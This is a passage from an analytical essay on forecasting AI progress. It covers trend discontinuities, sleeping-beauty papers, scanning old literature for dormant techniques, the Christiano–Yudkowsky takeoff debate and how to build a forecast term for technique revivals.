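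Grace also observes that an apparent jump is often the start of a faster trend. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, by 140 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

Chess has the longest AI record in the collection. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the rating of the best program on a Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress. The list's organisers moved some programs to a much faster computer at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists also rose sharply around then without a change of hardware, so software accounts for part of the rise. The record ends before leading conventional chess programs adopted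 neural networks in 2020, so it doesn't measure the effect of that change.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid hand-picked trends by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He rated 12 of the 50 (24%) as having a big one. He assumed that closer study would confirm a third of these as large and robust, which gives 4 out of 50, or roughly 10%. For a technology that has such a jump at all, he put the chance at about 1% a year.

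His sample is fairer, but his verdicts are rougher because he mostly relied on encyclopaedia entries. Detailed studies already existed for eight of the technologies. He had rated seven of these as plausible big discontinuities, but the studies confirmed only three of the eight. For AI, he raised the estimate to 30%, at perhaps 2% a year, and said he had no principled method for doing so. Arguably, he should have lowered it instead, because big jumps seem easier where few people have been trying to improve the measure, and thousands of researchers now compete on AI benchmarks.

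### Which results surprised forecasters?

Most of the cases have no forecasts from before the result, and for AlexNet there are only later recollections.

The surprise at AlphaGo is better documented. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone, guessed that a machine would need "maybe ten years" to win without a handicap, though he added that he did not like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the same year that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion. David Fotland, who had also written a Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

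Numerical forecasts were less pessimistic. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), a question on a public forecasting site, opened in December 2015 and drew 131 forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), their forecast stood at 30% before the news about Fan Hui and rose to 90% after it. If the chance stayed at 30% every year, the average wait would be a little over three years, far less than ten. Just before the match with Lee Sedol in March, forecasters on two public sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance, so its victory was the expected result.

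Extrapolating from past progress worked better than the experts' guesses. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, used this method to predict superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. The programs behind that trend were written by one or two people and ran on modest hardware. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20, and the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. Much of the surprise was how much effort a company would put into Go, which no one could have learned from studying old algorithms.

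For reasoning models, the best available record of expectations is from a 2022 forecasting tournament, held two years before o1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that two groups, one of them superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

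| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These were real surprises. General caution about technology does not explain them, because the same forecasters overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The Olympiad result in July 2025 came from reasoning models. But ordinary language models had already made fast progress on MATH and MMLU before o1, so forecasters had underestimated AI progress generally, and the table cannot show how much of the Olympiad surprise was due to reasoning training. Measuring that would require forecasts of benchmark scores made in the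 summer of 2024, just before o1 came out.

The tournament results are also a reason to treat surprise and departure from trend separately. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule.

Extending a trend worked for Atari games as well. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored predictions he had made a year earlier. He had extended a graph of the best median score across the games by eye, on a scale where 100% is a professional tester, and had given an 80% chance that the score would end 2017 between 300% and 500%. It reached 434%, but the system that achieved this used far more computation than earlier ones. The best comparable result with roughly the old resources was 223%, so the forecast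 would have been too high without the extra computation.

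## Can a dormant technique be recognised before it returns?

A dormant technique has no recent trend to extend, so a forecaster needs some other sign that it is about to return. No method yet has a good record of finding such signs. Citation records reliably identify neglected papers only after researchers have started to cite them. Researchers can forecast which topics will grow, but mostly by picking topics that are already growing. AI systems can now find forgotten results in old papers and reimplement published methods. Using them to search for dormant techniques is the most promising approach, although there is little evidence so far that they can pick out the few worth reviving.

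### Sleeping beauties

A sleeping beauty is a paper that other researchers rarely cite for years and then cite heavily. Anthony van Raan of Leiden University coined the term in 2004. Early studies chose their own cut-offs for how long and how deep the neglect had to be. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cut-offs with a single number, the beauty coefficient. It measures how far a paper's yearly citations fall below a straight line from its first year to its best year:

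B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to t = t_m

ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_m − c_0) × t / t_m

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, t_m is the year with the most citations, and c_m is the number in that year. Dividing by c_t makes early citations lower the score, and the minimum of 1 avoids division by zero.

Suppose nobody cites a paper in years 0 to 4, and 20 papers cite it in year 5, its peak year. The line rises by 4 a year, so the paper falls short of it by 4, 8, 12 and 16 in years 1 to 4, and B is 40. If those 20 citations came in year 10 instead, with none before, B would be 90. A paper whose citations rose steadily by 4 a year would score 0.

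Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22 million papers. A score of 40 would put a paper in the top 1%. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, which researchers began to cite heavily around 2002. There is no natural gap between the scores of sleeping beauties and those of other papers, so any estimate of how common sleeping beauties are depends on the definition. Aghayeva, in *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, mentions estimates that differ at least a hundredfold.

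The table compares three definitions. The medical figure comes from *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019), the engineering figure from *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015), and the last row from *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science* (Dey, Roy and colleagues, 2017).

| Papers studied | Early neglect | Later citations | Share that awakened |
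|---|---|---|---|
| Little-cited medical papers | at most 1 citation a year for 5 years | at least 5 a year for 5 years | 0.12% |
| Little-cited papers in engineering and computer science | at most 1 a year for 10 years | at least 5 a year for 10 years | 0.03% |
| Computer science papers with 20 or more citations by 2011 | under a fifth of the later peak for 10 years | no further requirement | 2.9% |

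The last figure is much higher because it leaves out the great majority of papers, which never gathered 20 citations. The first two rows, in which between one in 3,000 and one in 1,000 papers awakened, are a better guide for a forecaster looking through neglected papers. The odds also fall the longer a paper is neglected. Among medical papers published around 2000, doubling the length of neglect reduced the number of awakenings roughly eightfold.

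### Can citations predict an awakening?

In standard models of citation, papers attract new citations partly because they already have some, and interest fades with age. A paper that is rarely cited at first never recovers in these models, so Ke and colleagues conclude that the models cannot predict delayed recognition. They also shuffled the citations among physics papers while preserving their order in time. After the shuffle, no paper scored above 30 on their measure of delayed recognition, whereas with the real citations one physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

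Dey and colleagues tried to identify sleeping beauties early with a classifier. It used 14 facts about each paper, such as the type of venue, the authors' records and the range of fields that cited it. They tested it on 2,300 sleeping beauties and 2,300 other papers, all published between 1960 and 1980. With the information available in 1980, 73% of the papers it flagged were sleeping beauties, and it caught 45% of the sleeping beauties in the test. With the information available in 1995, those figures rose to 80% and 65%.

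In real use, a far smaller share of the classifier's warnings would be right, because half of the test papers were sleeping beauties, compared with 2.9% of the well-cited papers in the full dataset. At that rate, 10,000 papers would include 285 sleeping beauties. The classifier would flag about 130 of these along with about 1,600 other papers, so only 7% or 8% of its warnings would be right. If one paper in a thousand were a sleeping beauty, fewer than one warning in 300 would be right.

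The test also made the classifier's task too easy. Dey and colleagues describe the 1980 result as identifying papers immediately after publication, but some were already 20 years old by then. The classifier had also learned from the later success of other papers from the same period, which nobody could have known in 1980.

A study of AI papers is even less informative about prediction. *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm* (Hu, Chen and Cui, 2023) compares the shape of 5,245 AI papers' citation histories with that of Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, a classic sleeping beauty. It reports 52 sleeping beauties among the closest 1% of matches and 262 among the closest 5%. But those counts are just 1% and 5% of 5,245, so the method would have returned them for any set of that many papers. The sample also included only papers that were already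 highly cited.

Patents may give an earlier sign. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (van Raan, 2016) reports that patents cited 29% of the sleeping beauties in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of all papers. Sometimes the patent came before the scientific awakening, and van Raan and Winnink find that this is becoming more common in medicine. An inventor who cites a neglected paper may well have found a use for it. But both studies began with papers that had already awakened, so they don't show how many neglected papers are cited in a patent and then stay neglected.

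### Why citations are a poor stand-in for capability

Even a perfect forecast of citations would not predict what AI systems can do. Almost nobody cited Linnainmaa's thesis on backpropagation before the 2010s. By then neural-network researchers had been using the rediscovered method for decades, so the later citations gave Linnainmaa credit but did not improve any network.

Citation records can also make a technique look dormant while people are using it. Dey and colleagues count a 1973 paper on the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states behind a signal, as a sleeping beauty that a later tutorial on speech recognition awakened. Engineers had used the algorithm in digital communications throughout the supposed sleep. Citations can rise for reasons unrelated to a method's performance, too. Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for an index of scientific citations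 became popular around 2000, partly because of a debate about using citations to judge journals and researchers.

Citation research suggests that the people most likely to revive a technique may work in a field its inventors never had in mind. About 80% of the thousand papers with the highest beauty coefficients received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a conflict in a karate club, for example, became famous only when network scientists adopted the club as a standard test for their algorithms. Diffusion models similarly apply an idea from statistical physics to image generation. A search limited to AI journals would therefore miss some candidates.

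### Official scanning programmes

Governments have tried to automate horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes an early attempt called Signtific, a forecasting platform that US defence agencies were developing. A committee received its output and found it of no use for forecasting disruptive technologies. The data lacked detail, and nobody had recorded which region or culture each contribution came from. The committee still believed a better system was possible.

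The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a more ambitious programme called FUSE from 2011 to 2017. Its hypothesis, stated in IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, was that new technical capabilities leave traces in papers and patents as they emerge. IARPA wanted software that could process this literature in English and Chinese, pick out emerging technical terms, and show analysts the evidence for each choice.

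*A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) describes how hard it was for FUSE to define success. Murdick was the programme's founding manager. After trying many scores, the programme agreed that for a system to be minimally useful, at least a third of the terms on its list should become prominent, and the list should contain at least half of all the terms that do. If 100 terms become prominent, a list of 150 that includes 50 of them just passes.

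Klavans and colleagues, funded by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested a newer method against this standard. They used citation links to group tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities, then predicted which communities would increase their share of the world's publications by more than 8% a year over three years. Their score combined four indicators: how recently the community had peaked, how new its papers were, whether it had begun to cite newer work, and how many of its papers appeared in leading journals.

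The method met the standard in six of nine broad fields. Only about 5% of the larger communities in computing grew exceptionally after 2014, but 43% of those the method selected did, and its selection included 65% of all the fast growers. Eight of its top ten choices in computing were correct, including software-defined networks and the internet of things. The method showed real predictive skill in a large-scale test, but it predicts only the number of papers.

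### What growth indicators miss

The method's success depends heavily on avoiding topics past their peak. The table shows how often communities with at least 20 papers a year grew exceptionally after 2013.

| Years since the community's peak | Communities | Share that grew exceptionally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,397 | 17.9% |
| 1 | 2,379 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1,814 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1,555 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,543 | 0.1% |
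| More than 5 | 13,150 | 0.03% |

Only 4 of the 13,150 communities in the last row grew exceptionally. A forecaster who predicted that none would grow exceptionally would almost always be right, but would miss every revival among them.

Klavans and colleagues measure growth from a community's old peak, which makes revivals look rarer than they are. A community at its peak must increase its share by 26% over three years to qualify. One that peaked ten years ago must reach 2.7 times its old peak share by the end of the three years. If its share has since fallen to half the peak, it must grow by about 76% a year, so a strong revival could easily fall short. Smaller comebacks are more common. Among communities of every size, about 4% of those more than five years past their peak set a new peak the following year, though many of these communities are so small that a handful of papers could be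 enough.

A dormant technique attracts few new papers, so an indicator of growing activity, however it is defined, cannot detect the technique until its return has begun. The warning may come much later. Convolutional networks ranked third in the AI forecasts that Klavans and colleagues made for the years after 2018, but by then AlexNet was six years old and the community working on them was publishing more than 4,000 papers a year.

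Growth is also little help in singling out techniques when a whole field is expanding. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky et al., 2021) applied the same 8% threshold to 600 AI communities and forecast exceptional growth for 161 of them, more than a quarter, which is too many to help much in choosing what to study.

### Adding human judgement

CSET has also tried combining publication data with expert discussion. In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) started with papers by researchers linked to the US Department of Defense and located them on CSET's map of nearly 87,000 research clusters. They selected AI clusters whose recent papers were cited unusually often by papers in other clusters, and invited a small group of AI researchers to discuss at most 20 of these clusters.

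The researchers said the list introduced them to work they did not know, although those with the largest professional networks found it less useful. They also noticed that large language models were missing from it, two years after ChatGPT made them famous. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute this partly to the delay between a discovery and the papers about it, and partly to how they chose the clusters. They say that data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions. Experts found the method helpful in the single workshop that tested it, but no forecasts were scored, so the test does not show that the method can predict anything.

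The CSET method might suit revivals better than the Klavans score in one respect, because it ranks each cluster's growth only against clusters of similar size and age. An old topic that starts growing again can therefore stand out among other old topics, even if it grows more slowly than a new one. Adding citations from other clusters would also be sensible, since most of the top sleeping beauties succeeded because of other fields. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on past revivals.

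IARPA's other programme, ForeST, relied on people's forecasts. According to IARPA's *ForeST*, it funded SciCast, a public forecasting tournament on science and technology. SciCast used a combinatorial prediction market, in which participants can bet on how one event would change the chance of another. This could suit revivals, because a forecaster might expect an old method to return only if a particular chip or dataset appears. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports more than 10,000 participants, more than 700 questions, and accuracy that was at best 40% above its benchmarks. However, someone has to write each question, and few people would write one about a technique they had forgotten.

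### Finding forgotten knowledge by machine

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described "undiscovered public knowledge". He meant conclusions that follow from published papers but that nobody has drawn, because no one has read the right papers together.

1. Some medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have thicker blood and platelets that clump easily.
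2. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and reduces clumping.
3. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other, so nobody had suggested fish oil as a treatment. Swanson did, and a small clinical trial a few years later supported the idea.

The delta rule's return follows the same pattern, because Schlag and colleagues matched a known defect of linear attention with a remedy from 1960. A computer could search for such matches systematically, but the hard part would be ranking them. A thousand old techniques and a hundred known defects of current models make 100,000 pairs, nearly all of them useless.

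Language models have made the search much easier. In October 2025, researchers using GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a well-known website listed as open. An OpenAI executive at first presented these as new solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, objected that "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem.

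Finding these existing solutions was useful and shows that language models can recover results that specialists have overlooked. Dormant AI techniques are harder to recognise. An Erdős problem states exactly what to look for, and a correct proof remains correct. But an old machine-learning paper seldom mentions the modern problem it might help with, and whether its method works depends on today's data, chips and the other methods used with it.

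### Can language models tell which ideas will work?

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can anticipate AI research, using 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In one task, a model received the main references of a later paper and had to write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 scored the similarity to the real paper from 1 to 10, including for abstracts it had written itself.

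| What the test compared with the real paper | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same category | 1.3 |
| One of the paper's own main references | 4.3 |
| Abstract written by GPT-5 | 5.6 |
| Abstract written by a GPT-5 agent that could search earlier papers | 5.9 |
| A paraphrase of the real paper | 10.0 |

GPT-5 did only moderately better than repeating one of the references. The task also supplied the references, whereas recognising a dormant technique is mostly a matter of choosing the right old paper. When Ajith and colleagues used their models to simulate a full year of AI research, the resulting papers were less diverse and less novel than the real ones. This suggests that such models may not turn to neglected ideas, though newer models may do better.

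In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and others tested whether models can forecast which research ideas will work, a different skill from forecasting what researchers will write. The models were given pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and had to predict which would score higher on the benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search the literature was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. Its accuracy on unpublished ideas was also about 64%.

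This is probably the best evidence that a machine can judge a technique before anyone runs the experiment. Such a model would still be a weak filter for old papers. Suppose one dormant technique in 100 is worth reviving, and the model judges each one correctly 77% of the time. A favourable verdict then raises the chance that a technique is worth reviving from 1% to about 3%. With 64% accuracy, the chance stays below 2%. That would help someone decide what to test first, but it would not justify forecasting that a particular technique will return.

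A model may correctly identify which old techniques came back only because its training text includes the outcome, a problem that does not arise with new ideas. Researchers could avoid this by training a model only on text from before, say, 2012, having it rank the techniques that were dormant then, and checking the ranking against the techniques that later returned.

### Testing old methods automatically

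Software agents could test old techniques directly instead of predicting which ones will work. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, measures how well agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 without seeing the original code, graded on 8,316 separate requirements. The best agent in the first tests, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the marks. On three of the papers, doctoral-level researchers reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. In ResearchCodeBench, a related test from later in 2025, models had to restore key passages of code removed from recent papers' programs, and the best model restored 37% of them correctly.

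Those models are now well over a year old, and current agents are far more capable, so the scores are best read as a lower limit. Costs were already modest then, with OpenAI estimating about $400 for a 12-hour attempt at one paper with o1. Small training runs can cost even less. A graphics chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second completes a run of 10^19 FLOP in about seven hours, which costs roughly $20 if the chip rents for $3 an hour.

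To find out whether an old technique is useful today, an agent would have to reproduce the original result, fit the technique into a modern model, find suitable settings, and compare it with a well-tuned rival at equal compute. After one careless attempt, the agent could easily reject a good method, as Kimi Linear's gate function showed. Even a careful small test would miss a technique whose gain appears only at larger scale.

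However, automated testing could produce the record of failures that published research lacks. If AI agents tested several hundred randomly chosen dormant methods and someone published every result, forecasters would know how often an old technique helps.

### Signals before and after the return

The signals differ in when they appear as well as in how accurate they are.

| Signal | Best measured result | When it appears |
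|---|---|---|
| Citation history | 73% of warnings correct in a balanced test, perhaps 7% in realistic use | mostly after the return |
| Growth in publications | 43% of selected computing topics grew exceptionally | after the return has begun |
| A model's judgement of competing ideas | 77% correct on published ideas, 64% on unpublished ones | before any experiment |
| A working test of the revived method | five of eight revivals reached wide use | at the start of the return |

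The first two results concern attention from researchers, so only the last two bear directly on whether a method works. The five methods in the last row are convolutional networks, temporal-difference learning, delta-rule memory, LSTMs and diffusion models. That share is surely too high as a general rate, because people remember successful revivals better than failed ones. But a successful test is far stronger evidence than anything in a neglected paper's citation record.

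Such a test can give warning only after researchers take up the old method again, but that can still be before the method spreads. A convolutional network won its first image contest in May 2011, more than a year before AlexNet. Diffusion models matched the best rival image generators in 2020, two years before the text-to-image systems that made them famous. Schlag and colleagues published their delta-rule experiments in 2021, four years before Kimi Linear.

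A good comparison is a better guide to a revived technique's prospects than the excitement around it. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and evolution strategies both returned with impressive first results, but comparisons of the computation or data they needed, published at the same time or within months, gave forecasters good reason to expect little from them.

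## How should a forecast allow for revivals?

In most cases, a forecast should extend the recent trend and give a small, separate probability to a revival big enough to break it. The trend already includes the gains from past revivals, so adding an average gain for future ones usually counts revivals twice. The separate probability is for rare, large changes that a short record may have missed. Its size should depend on whether AI can progress in jumps, which has long been disputed, and on how much compute a better method needs before its advantage appears.

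### The case for gradual progress

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the technology itself, because the worse version is easier to build. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already transform the world, so he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

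When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online, Christiano argued that the leading projects in a well-funded field have already made the easy improvements. This reason applies more directly to old techniques. Adding one missing component can suddenly make a single team's system work, but it seldom improves the field's best system by much. Areas with little funding are easier to improve quickly, and he gives AlphaGo as an example. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that computer Go had received extremely little investment, but he still thought AlphaGo was only a few years ahead, which fits the rough estimate of 2.5 years from handicap games.

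Katja Grace's historical data give this view some support. Sixteen of her trends tracked product features, such as the size of ships, which she defines as qualities that are useful but not the main point of the activity. These trends had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, many of them not robust, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Jumps therefore seem more common in things that people are not trying hardest to improve. But Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question, and she found discontinuities more common than she had expected. On average, large, robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

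### The case for one missing insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that similar designs can produce different results. In his view, a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights may have less than 95% of the ability of one with all 20. He argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained little that was new to AI, and that chimpanzees have most of the "brain tech" of humans but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon.

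Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that had never mattered before. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems and would quickly make any small change that greatly improved them. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that such changes exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's reply seems strong for abilities that companies already measure. It is weaker for a change that brings no benefit until several other parts are in place, because companies would have no early improvement to follow.

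Yudkowsky also expects feedback to magnify small differences. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 others on average, but grows if it leads to 1.001. AI that improves AI research could have a similar threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation puts the recent figure at 9%, and it is probably rising. Below the threshold, a revived technique could still speed up research, but progress would not keep accelerating on its own.

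Part of this disagreement is about the effects of steady progress, not about jumps in the sense used here. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Few people might notice the year it went from 5 to 15, but the year it went from 66 to 200 would transform society. The trend in IQ never changes, so adding a term for jumps in IQ would not help a forecaster, who would instead need to know which level matters.

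Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a larger jump. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that no one has discovered yet, and that a small team could use it to go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence quickly and with very little compute. He concedes that breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare where large profits are at stake. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, which combined two very old things. This example shows that people can overlook something obvious, although far fewer people were trying to improve suitcases than now work on AI.

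### What an overlooked paper would mean for each side

Christiano thinks a published technique is unlikely to yield a huge gain, because any competitor can read the paper and try it. This argument depends on a quick trial revealing the gain. But a trial can fail because of one wrong setting, unsuitable chips or too little compute, as earlier cases showed.

How broadly a forecaster defines the field also matters. Thousands of people may work on language models while only two work on a particular old design. Christiano accepts that a technique that starts behind can overtake the leaders by improving faster, but he expects people to adopt it while it is still slightly worse than its rivals, or not much better. A forecaster could then watch the two trends converge.

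The history of rockets shows how a forecaster could see a jump coming. A ballistic missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to beat the speed record set by planes by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of shorter-range rockets could have predicted the jump. In AI, the equivalent is to track a revived method on small tasks and estimate when it will overtake the standard method on large ones.

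If Yudkowsky and Byrnes are right, forecasters may have nothing to track, because the missing insight could already be published in a design that does nothing impressive for lack of one other technique. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that starts working only after its developers learn about batch normalization, a 2015 technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. REINFORCE is a little like this, since it worked poorly on language until researchers could start from a pretrained model. Yet the first reasoning models were only about a year ahead of trend. Adding a missing technique can therefore make a failing method work without producing a large first step at the frontier.

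### What a fitted trend already contains

Researchers can rarely observe progress in algorithms directly. They usually measure capability C and training compute T, assume C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms, and solve for A. If capability rises 12-fold while compute rises 4-fold, they attribute the remaining factor of 3 to algorithms. That factor includes new inventions, better data (unless they count it separately) and any old techniques revived during the period. Extending the trend in A into the future assumes that these sources will together keep contributing at about the same pace.

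The same applies to larger changes. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries that led to current language models, including four from 2010 or later: modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), training on human feedback (2022) and long reasoning (2024). A trend fitted to the period since 2010 therefore already includes a landmark about every four years. A forecast that extends this trend and then adds a bonus for "the next paradigm" counts that paradigm twice.

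Small revivals hardly matter compared with the uncertainty in the trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites two estimates of algorithmic progress across all stages of development, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, so the gap between them grows by a factor of nearly 3 every year. Delta-rule memory, N-gram lookup and mixture of experts gave a combined gain of about 2.5-fold over nearly a decade.

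A separate term for jumps is justified in three situations:

- The record is too short to include rare events. If large jumps arrive at a rate of 4% a year, a ten-year record has a 67% chance of containing none.
- The rate is likely to change. AI agents that cheaply retest thousands of old methods could make revivals more frequent than they have been.
- A particular revived method has done well in a controlled test, and leading developers have not yet adopted it. The forecaster can then use the measured gain instead of a general rate.

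### Building the term

The forecast's term for revivals needs a yearly rate, a distribution of sizes, and a choice between a jump in level and a change of slope. The following example uses invented inputs. An AI index has risen by an average of 10 points a year, and jumps in level occur at a rate of 4% a year. Of these jumps, 60% equal one year of progress (10 points), 30% equal three years (30 points) and 10% equal ten years (100 points). The average jump is therefore 25 points, and jumps add an average of 0.04 × 25 = 1 point a year.

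Steady growth accounts for 9 of the 10 points a year if the past record contains its normal share of jumps, and for all 10 if the record happens to contain none. The table shows the forecast for the next five years in each case.

| Jumps in the next five years | Probability | Rise if the record has its normal share of jumps | Rise if the record has no jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 45 | 50 |
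| One, worth 1 year | 9.8% | 55 | 60 |
| One, worth 3 years | 4.9% | 75 | 80 |
| One, worth 10 years | 1.6% | 145 | 150 |
| Two or more | 1.8% | at least 65 | at least 70 |
| Average | | 50 | 55 |

In the first case, the average rise is the same as the forecast from the trend alone. A forecaster who added the jumps to the full 10 points a year would get 55, which is 5 points too high. The term still changes the forecast, because the most likely rise is now 45 and there is about an 8% chance of 75 or more. It is mainly useful for describing the spread of outcomes, which matters a great deal to anyone preparing for the worst case.

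The example's inputs are roughly in line with the evidence. Its rate of 4% lies between the earlier estimates of 2.5% and 5% for clear breaks in AI trends, although those breaks were changes of slope rather than jumps. Jumps supply 10% of all progress in the example, compared with 14% in Grace's data, which probably overstate the usual share. Grace also gives a rate of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, but this is a poor guide to AI because many of her trends include centuries of slow progress.

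Sizes are harder to choose. None of the eight revivals counted earlier clearly reached ten years, so giving that size a 10% share is generous. If a technique improves only part of a system, the rest of the system limits the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a formula for two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two processes each use half the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency. A forecaster can therefore ask what share of the total compute an old technique could remove. That share limits the efficiency gain, but not the gain from a technique that gives a system a new ability.

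### Level or slope?

Suppose instead that a revival raises steady growth from 10 to 15 points a year. Five years after the change, the index is 25 points higher than it would have been, the same as after an average jump in the example. After 20 years it is 100 points higher. But the change may come late in the forecast period or not at all. If it has a 2% chance of happening each year, allowing for one such change adds only about 1 point to the average five-year forecast, but about 18 points to a 20-year forecast. Changes of slope therefore matter most in long forecasts, or when a change has already begun.

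After an apparent jump, a forecaster should raise the probability of faster progress to come instead of simply moving the old trend line upwards. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 historical trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. AlexNet and reasoning models fit the pattern, since both began with a modest lead that grew in later years.

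### How compute could limit a jump

The usual formula, C = A × T, implies that an algorithm 100 times better makes AI 100 times more capable at any level of compute. The growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs suggests that this is wrong for some of the most important advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of algorithm quality (A) and compute (T). A better algorithm helps only until A reaches T, so capability cannot exceed T². The table shows the effect of raising A from 10 to 1,000, in arbitrary units.

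| Training compute T | Capability with A = 10 | Capability with A = 1,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10-fold |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100-fold |

If researchers dropped the better algorithm after a test at T = 10 and revived it at T = 100, capability would jump 10-fold. Progress would also be faster afterward, because until T reaches 1,000, ten times more compute brings 100 times more capability with the revived algorithm, compared with ten times more with the one it replaced. In this model, the available compute limits the size of the jump, however good the old idea is.

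Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit. The evidence for scale-dependent gains comes from a few known methods, so it cannot rule out Byrnes's undiscovered method that needs very little compute. The paper also suggests, as a counterpoint, that recent algorithms may favour large scale because researchers expected more compute and looked for methods that would use it. They had little reason to seek algorithms they did not have the compute to run, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself with a fixed amount, the search might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs. Academic laboratories already do some of this work.

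That leaves room for neglected methods that work well at small scale. They are perhaps less likely to come from the 1980s or 1990s, when every experiment was small and researchers had a good chance of noticing them. More recent papers may be a better place to look, since the leading laboratories have had little use for a technique that helps only small models. A forecaster can let the size of a possible jump grow with compute for methods that need large scale, but not for these. Claims about small-scale methods should also be easier to settle, because a convincing test needs only a small training run.

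## Should forecasters and monitors scan old literature?

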